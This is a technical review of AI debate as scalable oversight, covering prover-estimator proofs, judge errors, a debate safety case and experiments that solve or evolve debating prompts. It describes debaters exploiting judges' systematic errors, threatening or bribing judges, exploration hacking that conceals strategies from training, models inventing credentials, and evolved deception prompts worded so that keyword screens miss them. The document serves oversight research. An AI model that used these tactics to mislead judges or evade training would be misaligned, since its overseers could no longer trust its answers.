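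The same move hurts an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest Bob can still say that exactly one is false. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only ten percentage points, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion, and Alice can earn only a small reward for correcting him. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

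Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, against any Bob. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who holds her average payoff to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1).

So Alice loses by answering wrongly, even if nobody can locate her errors. If she almost always has a stable argument, she answers nearly every question correctly at equilibrium. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. Bob has to move second because the proof constructs his strategy by playing Alice's against itself many times.

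Alice's payoff depends on how often the answers are right, unlike a model's win rate against its own copy. Researchers can therefore use it to check training without an answer key. A low payoff is a sign that training has failed, and a payoff near the honest level implies correct answers, provided that Bob is playing well.

The guarantee has limits. Alice loses if her argument is true but unstable, so the protocol is safe but useless on such questions. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them. The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly. With ρ = 4 and three levels it is 1/256, although this still compares well with older recursive debate. In the older version, a Bob who guesses among ten subclaims at each of three levels finds a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 debates,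 whereas the new protocol gives a usable training signal after on the order of 64 debates.

Bob's computing needs are a more serious difficulty. The bound on them contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. He may need far less in practice, but "comparable effort" holds only if q stays small. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its construction uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can carry it out, and whether training finds such a Bob is a question for the reinforcement-learning experiments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

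### When the judge is wrong

In all of these proofs, the human's judgments are correct by definition, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out. Random mistakes do little harm, because they average out over many debates. But a debater can learn where the judge makes systematic mistakes and steer the debate towards them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* compares systematic mistakes to bugs in a program, and adds that a debater could also try bribes or threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out.

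Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tried to build such mistakes into the game. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Irving would let Bob overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that holds up no matter which answers Bob overwrites.

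It is hard to decide what ε should be a fraction of. A judge may be right on 99% of the questions that people normally ask, while trained debaters steer every debate to the remaining 1%. A reader of the post raised the opposite problem. The questions that bear on any one dispute are a tiny part of all questions, so Bob could overwrite every one of them within his allowance, and Alice would lose even when she is right. Irving suggested raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little. That is workable, but it finds the largest ε that leaves the system useful, and the judge's real error rate may be higher than that.

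In a recursive debate the judge sees only the last small claim, so one mistake there can decide the whole question. Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they showed that a judge's systematic errors could allow a dishonest debater to win, and argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also warned that enlarging a jury doesn't remove the majority's error if its members share biases, and that a jury should be assessed on the worst claims a debater can steer towards.

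If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 87% of the time. But if they all err on the same questions, seven judges are no better than one. A debater who can choose what to argue about will look for questions on which most of the judges err.

Language models seem to be poor jurors for this reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that model judges' errors were so correlated that the best single judge did better than the panel. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested juries in debates on scientific and technical claims. When seven different models discussed their verdicts after a debate, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of one model, it went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. The different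 models also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The debaters argued assigned claims and did not look for the jury's weak points. The result is encouraging for diverse juries, but it does not test the case that most concerned Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

### The premises of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI's sketch of one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a sealed data centre, and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, and the intended protocol is prover-estimator debate. The argument has four premises.

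| Premise | What it concerns | What a solved game over prompts could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Training | That it has not, if a prompted opponent exploits the trained debater |
| At every such equilibrium, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases | The game and the judge | Error rates at equilibrium among the prompts tried, on questions with known answers |
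| The error rate stays low in use because training continues | Training during use | Nothing |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors | Deployment | Nothing |

The premise about the game rests on an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and asks human judges about every branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and those answers have to be true. UK AISI lists several ways the answers could turn out false. Some truths may be hard to establish by step-by-step argument, for example a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. A debater may define the same word differently in two subclaims, each of which looks fine to a judge who sees only that one, and prover-estimator debate has no defence against this. The judges may share a bias. Small errors in the inputs may also change the outcome, which is the stability problem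 again. UK AISI left the space for evidence on stability blank.

The premise about training may fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies, such as using a counterargument it is concealing, so that training never rewards them. Training then settles without reaching the equilibrium that the theorem describes. One check that UK AISI proposes is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her and see whether her reward falls. This searches for Bob's best response and measures his half of NashConv, which is how much he could gain by changing strategy. A language model writing new prompts for Bob could run a version of this check with less compute. The premise would be false if it found a prompt that sharply cut Alice's reward, but if it found none, further training might still find a strategy that did.

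UK AISI does not think anyone can make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. Its sketch of a safety case also defines honesty as giving correct answers, so even a completed case would not show whether debaters argue honestly.

### From every strategy to a few dozen prompts

The prover-estimator theorem covers every strategy that Alice could compute, while a table of thirty prompts for Alice and thirty for Bob covers only 900 pairs. But the theorem assumes an error-free human at the end of each debate. The debates in the table are scored by whichever judge the researcher used, with all its biases, so the table can show what happens when that assumption fails.

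The proof shows that every Alice has a suitable Bob, who is tailored to her. A researcher who adds an Alice to a table therefore has to search for a new Bob too. Otherwise the table could also mislead, because obfuscation may look like a winning strategy only because nobody has written the reply.

The researcher would also have to choose the right kind of equilibrium. If Alice must commit to a single prompt, the researcher finds Bob's best reply to each of Alice's prompts and picks the prompt that does best for Alice against that reply. In the invented game between honest evidence, authority and fabrication, committing to a single prompt guarantees a debater only 45%, while the mixed equilibrium guarantees 50%. The two calculations agree if Alice may commit to a random mix of prompts.

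Most debates that researchers have run differ from those the theorems describe. UK AISI observes that most experiments have used hidden stories from *QuALITY* and simple protocols with little recursion. When two models just exchange a few speeches about a story, neither splits claims into subclaims or states probabilities, so neither the guarantee against obfuscation nor the stability condition applies. A researcher could test the theory more directly by writing one prompt that tells Alice to bury a false step among many plausible ones, and using it under both sets of rules. If the theory carries over to language models, the prompt should do much worse under the rules that let Bob answer with probabilities.

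## Experiments that compute an equilibrium over argument styles

Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the idea of running an equilibrium solver on conversations between language models, with instructions as the moves. In their debate experiment, debaters could choose among three styles of argument, and an algorithm computed when to use each. The resulting strategies were hard to beat, but the experiment could not show whether they favour the truth, because the debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether summer is the best season.

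### Debate as a tree of instructions

In a payoff table, each strategy is a single prompt that a debater keeps for the whole debate. Gemp and colleagues instead let debaters pick a new instruction before every message. This makes debate an extensive-form game, like poker, which can be drawn as a tree whose branches are players' choices or outcomes of chance. A player can choose one of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logos (appealing to reason), ethos (to the speaker's authority) or pathos (to the audience's emotions). A fourth option, "any", gives the model no advice. A chance move then sets the random seed, and the language model writes a message based on the instruction, the seed and the debate so far. When the debate ends, a language model scores it.

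The players see every message but not the instruction behind it, much as poker players see each other's bets but not each other's cards. A debater can therefore only guess which style its opponent was aiming for.

Even a short debate allows many strategies. Suppose a debater speaks twice, choosing each time from three styles that can each produce two different messages. After the debater's first choice, its own message can come out in two ways and the opponent's reply in six, so the debater has to plan its second choice for 12 situations. That gives 3 × 3¹² complete plans, or about 1.6 million, which is far too many for a payoff table.

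### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids listing the plans by treating each decision separately. The example has only 37 decisions, namely the opening choice and 12 later ones for each of the three opening styles.

The algorithm plays the game against itself many times. After each pass, it works out for every decision how much better each option would have done than the mix it actually used. This difference is the option's regret, and the algorithm adds it to a running total R. On the next pass, it uses each option a with probability

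σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(a′),

where R⁺ is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The formula appears in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), which applies CFR to a party game of hidden roles. The full tree of that game is too big to search, so a neural network estimates the regrets.

Suppose a debater begins by using each style a third of the time. Against the opponent's current play, logos would win 60% of debates, ethos 50% and pathos 40%. The debater wins 50% on average, so the regrets are 10 points for logos, zero for ethos and −10 for pathos. On the next pass, the debater always uses logos. The opponent has also changed its play, and now logos would win 45%, ethos 60% and pathos 50%. The new regrets are zero for logos, 15 for ethos and 5 for pathos, which brings the totals to 10, 15 and −5. On the pass after that, the debater uses logos 40% of the time,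 ethos 60% and pathos never.

In a debate with several turns, the algorithm weights each decision by the probability that the opponent's choices and chance would lead to it if the debater were trying to reach it. This "counterfactual" weighting lets a debater learn what to do after an opening it currently never uses.

The mix may keep changing from one pass to the next, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average over all passes approaches a Nash equilibrium. In general, as Gemp and colleagues note, the average approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single fixed strategy. The distinction may matter here because they describe scoring each debater between 0 and 1, and the two scores need not add up to one.

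### What the solver achieved

Gemp and colleagues solved 200 debate games. When one of two debaters who always used the neutral instruction switched to the solver's strategy, its score rose by an average of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both used the solver's strategy, NashConv, which measures how much either could gain by switching to anything else in the tree, was 0.024. The solver's strategy therefore helped a good deal against a debater who didn't use it, and left an opponent little to exploit. An earlier, longer version of the paper reports the same two figures for 328 games.

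The low NashConv is less informative than it looks, because a working solver should produce a low value in almost any game of this kind. The value would also be low if the styles hardly differed, since a debater can't gain by switching between instructions that lead to the same text. The styles do seem to have blurred. One debater with the ethos instruction, for example, opened with how heartbreaking it is to see a hungry child cry, and only then mentioned being a teacher. When the larger of two PaLM 2 models classified 18,165 of its own debate messages by style, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It recognised logos in 96% of cases, ethos in 37% and pathos in 32%, so either it mostly wrote logical arguments whatever its instruction, or it took most arguments for logical ones when it read them back. The smaller model did better, with 75% of 100 messages.

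The gain of 0.106 may be partly luck, as can happen when picking the best of many candidate prompts. The solver chooses a strategy using the scores of the limited number of messages in the tree, and as Gemp and colleagues describe it, they measured the gain in that same tree. If all four instructions were equally good and won half their debates, and the solver had results from 24 debates for each, the luckiest would appear about ten percentage points better than "any" on average. Solving 200 games would not remove this bias, because the solver would pick a lucky instruction in each one. A cleaner test would score the chosen strategy on new messages. Gemp and colleagues took a step toward this in the earlier version of the paper, where they trained a small neural network to imitate the solver's choices so that it could be used in games the solver had not solved.

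### Why the results do not bear on truth

Gemp and colleagues took their twenty debate topics from a website for learners of English. The topics included whether rock and roll is the best kind of music, whether high school students should wear uniforms and whether 21 should be the legal driving age everywhere. Nearly all of them are matters of opinion, and there is no answer key, so these debates can't be used to measure judge accuracy.

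The scorer is also untested on debates. Gemp and colleagues checked it in their other two domains, trading fruit and scheduling meetings, where they could calculate the right payoff. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of three outcomes: a deal, a refusal and an unfinished negotiation. The larger model's average error was 6% of the payoff range for fruit and 7% for meetings, against 55% and 29% for the smaller model. The larger model still made some odd mistakes, such as treating a player in an unfinished negotiation as having already traded six kiwis for four blueberries, and then valuing the blueberries at the other player's prices. No calculation could expose a comparable mistake in a debate about school uniforms, so a strategy that exploited the scorer's biases would look like a good one.

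The sample messages suggest that this worry is practical. Under the ethos instruction, one debater wrote, "As a mother of four children, I can tell you", and another claimed a PhD in economics. A language model has no children or degrees, so both debaters were lying to the judge. Gemp and colleagues list both messages among the examples where the model followed its instruction correctly, which it did, since ethos means appealing to the speaker's standing. An instruction that sounds like harmless advice about rhetoric can produce fabrication, and if the scorer rewards fabrication, the solver will recommend it.

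Gemp and colleagues report only the two averages for debate, not the equilibrium mix of styles. The mix would help because it would show how often the solver recommended ethos. Even a mix of only logos would not show that debaters argue truthfully, because a debater can build a logical argument on false premises.

The fixed list of styles is another limit. In the fruit and meetings games, Gemp and colleagues let a language model add instructions through PSRO, using the simplest of their four search procedures. "Submissive" had the largest weight at the start of both games. After a few rounds, "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" had replaced it in the fruit game, and "assertive" and "happy" had replaced it in the meetings game. If adding a few instructions can change the equilibrium this much, an equilibrium over logos, ethos and pathos is weak evidence of what debaters would do with a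 longer list.

### Best responses with noise

CFR keeps a running total for every option, which is easy with three styles but impossible when the options are all the messages a debater could write. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, looked for methods that work in games this large. They assume a player can consult an oracle, a subroutine that finds a best response to everything the opponent has done so far. A language model plays roughly this role when it writes the strongest reply it can.

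If the opponent has played j₁, …, jₜ, a pure oracle returns the option i with the highest total payoff

U(i, j₁) + … + U(i, jₜ).

A smooth oracle adds a random number to each option's total before picking the highest. Without this noise, the debater is predictable. In the invented game of Plain, Bluff and Check, an opponent who can predict the debater's next prompt will always play the prompt that beats it. The noise makes the choice hard to predict when several options have similar totals, and it changes little when one option is clearly best.

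The difference becomes enormous in large games. With a pure oracle alone, according to an earlier result that Chen and colleagues cite, an efficient algorithm may be unable to keep its total regret below about √N in a game with N options. If messages are 1,000 bits long, that is 2^500, and no number of debates that anyone could run would bring the players near equilibrium. With a smooth oracle, a method called follow-the-perturbed-leader keeps total regret over T rounds to about

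√(T ln N).

For the same messages, ignoring constants, regret per round falls below 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues' theorem also bounds internal regret, which is what a player would have gained by switching from one option to another every time they chose the first. This extra bound is unnecessary for debate, because bounding ordinary regret is enough to reach a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

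An experiment to see whether noise helps real debaters used 100 questions from the easy subset of *QuALITY*, because the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did poorly on the hard subset. Three copies of the model played the two debaters and a judge who could not see the text. Debates lasted up to five rounds. In each round the judge gave the debaters feedback and a probability for each answer, and these probabilities served as the debaters' rewards.

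In the control condition, all three copies always chose the most likely next word. Chen and colleagues then imitated a smooth oracle in two ways. In one condition, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points to the probabilities each debater saw. In another, they let the debaters choose their words with some randomness. They also tried both together.

The judge was right more often in every noisy condition than in the control, and most often in the combined condition, where the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The judge also left fewer questions undecided in that condition (p = 0.035). With 100 debates per condition, a p-value of 0.045 corresponds to accuracy rising by roughly 12 percentage points, which would be a large effect if real. But the test was one-tailed, and Chen and colleagues compared three conditions with the control. The usual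 correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017.

Some of the improvement may also have come from a more decisive judge. Chen and colleagues counted a verdict of 50–50 as no answer, and in the control condition the judge often stayed near 50–50. One control transcript suggests that this was because the debaters repeated themselves. They were debating why an article about the magazine publisher Condé Nast mentions so many prices. One said the prices were there to show carelessness about money, and the other said they were there to show generous spending. In each of the last three rounds, both quoted the same passage about expense-account lunches. A model that always picks the most likely word can easily get stuck like this, and almost any randomness might have helped it find something new to say, whether or not it came from computing an equilibrium.

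The experiment did not compute an equilibrium either. Chen and colleagues did not measure how strategies fare against one another or how exploitable the debaters were, and five rounds is far fewer than the theory requires. They did measure judge accuracy, which Gemp and colleagues could not, and found modest evidence that varied arguments help a judge. The result does not show whether debaters at equilibrium would also help a judge.

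A more recent theorem connects regret with truth directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) studies a Proposer and a Responder who debate over many rounds. If the Proposer could in principle learn a rule that is always right, then

mistakes of the debate ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret.

The Responder's regret leaves out rounds in which there was nothing to refute, so it counts only missed opportunities. Two debaters with low regret therefore produce few wrong outcomes. The same work shows that debaters who minimise their losses without this allowance may fail completely, so it matters what regret measures. In the games of Gemp and colleagues, regret is a difference in the scorer's points. Driving it to zero makes a debater hard to beat in front of that scorer but does not guarantee correct outcomes.

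### No complete test so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed an equilibrium over model-written debating prompts on questions with known answers, though several have done part of this. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses model-written prompts and questions with known answers, but compares the prompts by their tournament win rates instead of solving a game. In *Debate to Deceive* (2026), Huang, Liang and colleagues measured how logos, ethos and pathos fare against one another on factual claims with known labels. They found a mostly cyclic pattern, but the differences were at most two points, too small to distinguish from chance with about 50 debates per pairing.

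Other studies have used similar mathematics on models that cooperate. *TRACER* (2026) uses regret matching, the rule CFR is built on, to choose moves in a conversation between models, and rewards the model that proposes an answer only if the answer is correct. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) looks for an equilibrium among models that reason together. No model in either study gains by misleading a judge, so the results can't show whether models would still argue truthfully if they could gain that way.

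*From Debate to Equilibrium* also argues that competition is inherently wasteful. If a debate has no equilibrium in single strategies, the debaters must keep randomising to avoid exploitation, and the paper concludes that their regret grows for as long as they play. This seems to treat randomising as a loss. By the usual definition, a debater at a mixed equilibrium expects no regret, because no single strategy would do better against the opponent's mix. So a debate has not necessarily failed if it never settles on one prompt.

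*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) solves for Nash equilibria between debaters who may not care about truth, but it uses a mathematical model without language models. The game changes substantially with how long the debate is, how often the debaters make errors and how much they value truth. When there are several equilibria, the paper assumes that the debaters reach the one that best serves the truth. This assumption is optimistic for a supervisor, who cannot choose the equilibrium.

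The complete experiment would need no new methods. Gemp and colleagues released their code as part of OpenSpiel, a public library of games and solvers, and a researcher can define a new dialogue game in it largely by writing text. The researcher could give the debaters a *QuALITY* story as private information, have the scorer pick an answer instead of rating arguments, and let PSRO add to a short starting list of prompts.

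## Experiments that evolve debating prompts in tournaments

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, by Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, comes closest to that complete test, although it ranks its model-written prompts instead of solving the game between them. Using a method they called DebateQD, they concluded that prompts evolved to persuade a judge carry over to new questions better than prompts evolved to lead the judge to the truth. That would be good news for debate, because developers can reward persuasion without an answer key. But in one of their runs, the highest-ranked prompts came from the family they had labelled "deception".

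### How DebateQD breeds prompts

"QD" stands for quality-diversity, an evolutionary search method that keeps the best candidates in each of several categories so that one successful category cannot crowd out the rest. The search began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families.

| Family | Two of the five starting prompts |
|---|---|
| Rationality | "You use logical deduction to win debates"; "You use statistics to win debates" |
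| Social proof | "Argue that your point of view is a scientist's consensus"; "There is a rise of feminism" |
| Authority | "You're god"; "You're the thesis director of your opponent" |
| Liking | "Use flattery towards your interlocutor"; "You are empathetic with your interlocutor" |
| Emotional appeal | "Your father just died yesterday"; "You are a serial killer" |
| Deception | "You lie"; "You invent data" |
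| Inept persuasion | "You use incoherent arguments"; "You use logical fallacies" |

Some of these are characters or opinions more than strategies, and the rise of feminism, for example, seems unlikely to help a debater argue about what Paul is doing in Tangier. More seriously, none of the 35 includes an instruction to quote accurately or to check the opponent's quotations. The rationality family is the closest to honest argument, but a debater who has to use statistics about a short story will probably have to make them up.

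The debates use stories from *QuALITY*, hidden from the judge as usual, and each debater makes two arguments of up to 150 words. The wrong answer is the option listed after the right one rather than the option that most tempted human readers, which should make judging easier than in most debates on these stories. But the debaters' and judge's instructions don't provide for verified quotations, so the judge can't tell a real line from an invented one unless the opponent objects convincingly.

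Playing all 595 pairs of 35 prompts in every generation would take a lot of compute, so Reedi and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each player meets the nearest-ranked opponent it has not yet played. With 35 prompts this takes six rounds, or 102 matches. Each match consists of four debates, one for each combination of side and speaking order. The judge must reply "1" or "2", and each prompt's score for the match is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gave to its side. One heavy defeat can therefore outweigh several narrow wins. If the judge gives a prompt 60% in three debates and 5% in the fourth, the prompt scores −4.5 and its opponent −2.8, so it loses the match despite winning three of the four debates.

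The results feed into Elo ratings. Within each family except the inept one, Reedi and colleagues dropped the lower-rated half and had a language model write replacements in the style of the survivors. In the inept family, they dropped the best prompts instead, to check that the ratings could detect bad arguing. They repeated this for 20 generations, for a total of about 385 prompts. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters served as debater, rewriter and judge.

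The rewriter's template includes the family's surviving prompts but not the prompts that the new one will have to beat. The instructions are to write a persuasive prompt that would work on many topics. DebateQD therefore looks for generally stronger prompts of each kind, while PSRO looks for a best response to the current equilibrium.

To test whether evolution helped, Reedi and colleagues built a baseline called StaticGen. They gave a model three starting prompts from each family and had it write as many new prompts as the evolutionary run did, without building on its own output. Excluding the inept family, the evolved prompts had an average rating of 544 and the static ones 412. If both sets of ratings are on the same scale, the Elo formula gives the evolved prompts an expected win rate of about 68% against the static ones. The evolved prompts were also more varied. In an embedding model,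 which places texts with similar content close together, they were on average 24% further apart than the static prompts.

### Two ways to score a prompt

Under the persuasion objective, a prompt's rating rises when it wins debates, whichever answer it defends. Under the truth objective, two prompts that argue for opposite answers have a single rating as a pair, and they share a reward when the judge picks the true answer. Each question also has a rating for its difficulty. The usual Elo formula treats the question as the pair's opponent and predicts how likely the pair is to lead the judge to the right answer.

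In such a pair, a debater assigned the false answer does best by arguing badly or admitting that the story contradicts it. If both prompts included the instruction "concede if the text is against you", the judge could be right almost every time, on any story. But the rewriter had to keep each prompt within its original family, and it is hard to write a prompt that tells the debater to concede and still counts as flattery or deception. This restriction may have made the truth objective perform worse than it otherwise would have.

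The rewriter's instructions changed along with the objective, although Reedi and colleagues present the comparison as changing only the objective. The rewriter had to write one prompt that was as persuasive as possible under the persuasion objective, but a pair that was more truth-seeking than its predecessors under the truth objective. The persuasion template also included an instruction to explain why the prompts would "achieve the most truthful answer possible". The same phrase appears in the truth template, so this looks like a copying mistake. The persuasion prompts may therefore be somewhat more honest than selection for winning alone would have made them.

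### How the deception prompts changed

In the run with the 7B model and 100 questions, the rationality family improved fastest and had an average rating above 750 by generation 16. Deception overtook it in the last two generations, although Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, describes generations 16 to 20 as a phase of convergence in which gains level off. With five prompts per family and a single run, the change could be chance, or it could be the start of a trend that the experiment ended too early to show.

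The deception prompts changed a great deal. Reedi and colleagues published a sample of them, with ratings, from generations 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The first five were "You lie", "You invent data", "You try to manipulate" and two that told the debater to overemphasise its qualifications and to claim falsely that everyone supports something. "You invent data" had the lowest rating, 332, while the rest were between 460 and 485. By generation 20, all five were long and began with "To convincingly win this debate". They told the debater to pose as the leading authority on the topic, cite personal achievements and stress an "overwhelming consensus" among experts.

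The rewriter had in effect merged the two starting prompts about qualifications and false support, and had dropped the words that revealed the deception. None of the published openings from generation 20 mentions lying. They read like advice from a book on public speaking, and could also belong to the authority or social proof families. A developer who screened prompts for words like "lie" and "invent" would miss them. But there is no expert consensus about a minor character in a science-fiction story, so a debater who follows these instructions will have to deceive the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) includes appeals to authority and to majority opinion among seven techniques that can bias model judges, so the instructions also target known weaknesses.

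The sample also casts doubt on how much the elaboration achieved. "You try to manipulate" survived unchanged for at least 15 generations. It was still the highest-rated of the five prompts at generation 10, and at generation 15 it trailed the best of the long prompts by 17 points, equivalent to losing about 52% of debates against it. The rating of this unchanged prompt had meanwhile risen from 485 to 628. Elo measures a prompt's standing relative to the others in the pool, so rising ratings do not show that the prompts are getting better at debating. The comparison with StaticGen is better evidence of improvement.

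### Whether winning goes with accuracy

The result most favourable to debate comes from a run with the 7B model and ten questions, in which prompts with higher ratings also had higher test accuracy (r = 0.892). Reedi and colleagues infer that rewarding debaters for winning leads to more truthful outcomes, though they call this relatively weak evidence about debate under optimal play.

The correlation covers all seven families, including the inept family, which was deliberately kept bad during evolution. Two debaters who use incoherent arguments give the judge almost no useful information, so that family probably has both low ratings and low accuracy. One such outlier can produce a high correlation on its own. If the other six families showed no relation between rating and accuracy, and the inept family lay five standard deviations below them on both measures, the correlation across all seven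 would be 0.75. At eight standard deviations, it would be 0.89. In the run with 100 questions, the inept family's average rating stayed below 300 while the rationality family's passed 750, so a wide separation is plausible, at least in the ratings.

The correlation may therefore show only that competent debaters inform a judge better than incoherent ones. A supervisor would want to know whether accuracy still rises with rating among competent debaters, and especially whether it rises or falls from the best rationality prompts to the best deception prompts. Recomputing the correlation without the inept family, and then within each remaining family, would help answer this.

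It is also unclear what "test accuracy" means here. The paper defines judge accuracy in the usual way, by having a prompt debate a copy of itself. But according to Reedi's thesis, the final evaluation produced win rates for the persuasion prompts and accuracy for the truth pairs. If the correlation used win rates on the test questions, it would show only that prompts that win on some questions also win on others, not whether they help the judge find the true answer.

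### What a smaller gap means

Reedi and colleagues compared the two objectives mainly by their generalisation gap, which is performance on the training questions minus performance on the test questions. A large positive gap suggests overfitting, meaning the prompts suit the particular questions used to select them. For each model and number of questions, they averaged the gaps of the 15 highest-rated prompts or pairs. The table gives these averages in percentage points, with persuasion first and truth second.

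| Questions | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 / 11.67 | 1.52 / 3.33 | −7.11 / 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 / 4.67 | −1.92 / 0.00 | −2.27 / −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 / 4.75 | 0.04 / 2.45 | −0.71 / 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 / 0.22 | −0.29 / −1.90 | −0.41 / 2.77 |

Persuasion had the lower gap in 10 of the 12 conditions, by as much as 13.94 points with the 7B model and three questions. Truth had the lower gap in the other two, by 1.61 points with the 32B model and 100 questions and by 3.73 points with the 72B model and five questions. Reedi reports that persuasion's advantage was statistically significant in eight conditions. However, the significance test seems to have resampled the 15 prompts but not the questions, so it leaves out the largest source of random variation in an experiment with three questions.

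This way of counting treats a negative gap as better than no gap. A negative gap means that prompts did better on questions not used to select them, probably because those questions were easier. If the best gap is the one closest to zero, persuasion does better in nine conditions instead of ten. Its average advantage also shrinks from 8.5 points with three questions to 0.7 points with 100, so most of the effect comes from experiments too small to rely on.

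How the prompts are selected could explain much of the difference. The truth objective selects pairs that scored well on the training questions, some of them by luck. Suppose that 35 pairs are equally good overall, but that each pair's accuracy varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best 15 on three questions will then score about 10 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 100 questions, the gap is about 2 points. The persuasion objective selects for winning instead, so it does not inflate training accuracy in the same way. Its smaller gap needn't mean that its prompts contain better reasoning.

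A small gap can also occur with poor accuracy. A pair that leads the judge to the truth in 70% of training debates and 62% of test debates has a gap of eight points, but a supervisor should still prefer it to a prompt that scores 55% on both and has no gap. Reedi and colleagues say that persuasion frequently matched or exceeded truth on the test questions, which would be a more useful result than the gaps. They support this claim with charts, but their tables cover only the gaps.

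If the persuasion scores are win rates, their gaps would be small for another reason. When every finalist plays every other, the average win rate is 50% however hard the questions are, so the average gap between two sets of questions is zero. But accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. If it varies by 20 points from question to question, two random sets of ten will typically differ by about nine points. The persuasion gaps with ten questions were −1.08, 0.04 and −0.71, which looks more like win rates than accuracy. However, some of the other average gaps are well away from zero, so win rates from a round robin among the 15 finalists cannot be the full explanation.

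### Lies that work on any question

Even if persuasion prompts do transfer better, they are not necessarily more truthful. A debater can claim to be the leading authority, backed by an overwhelming consensus, in the same speech every time, whereas exposing a misattributed quotation requires a close reading of each new story. The rewriter was instructed to produce prompts that would work on many topics, which favours such general-purpose claims.

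Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found a similar pattern in contests for business contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, and a client chose between two agents based only on their statements. After each session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. When agents weren't told whether deception was allowed, one round of rewriting raised a Qwen3 model's win rate from 8% to 44% and the share of its turns that contained deception from 52% to 68%. Ying and colleagues then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every new scenario with strategies developed when they were encouraged to deceive, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won about two thirds.

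The comparison is imperfect because the "honesty-guided" agents still deceived in roughly 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more deceptive claims per session with honesty guidance than without any guidance. An agent's rival also could not see its private profile, whereas both debaters in DebateQD have read the story and can expose a made-up claim. Ying and colleagues show that a thoroughly dishonest strategy can transfer very well, but given these limits, they do not show that deception would win a debate.

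Reedi and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. They conclude from their results that persuasion optimisation should not be used alone, because it can encourage deceptive strategies, and they suggest combining it with truth optimisation where true answers are available. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) support this warning with evidence from another training method. Reinforcement learning for persuasion alone raised the number of fabrications per game more than fourfold.

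### The same model family in every role

Reedi and colleagues used only Qwen 2.5 models so that differences between model families would not confound the results. However, the prompts may have adapted to the biases of that one family. The rewriter's preferences among instructions and the judge's preferences among arguments come from the same or similar training, so a style can spread because Qwen models favour it. In the thesis, Reedi acknowledges that systematic biases in the judge could favour certain kinds of argument.

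Models from one family also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that the judges would have given themselves, especially when both models come from the same provider or family. DebateQD is partly protected from this because it measures judge accuracy against an answer key. But the judge still decides who wins each debate, and the persuasion objective selects prompts based on those wins.

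An easy check would be to show the same debates to judges from other model families and see whether deception still does best. Model judges share errors, so adding more of them would help less than adding independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

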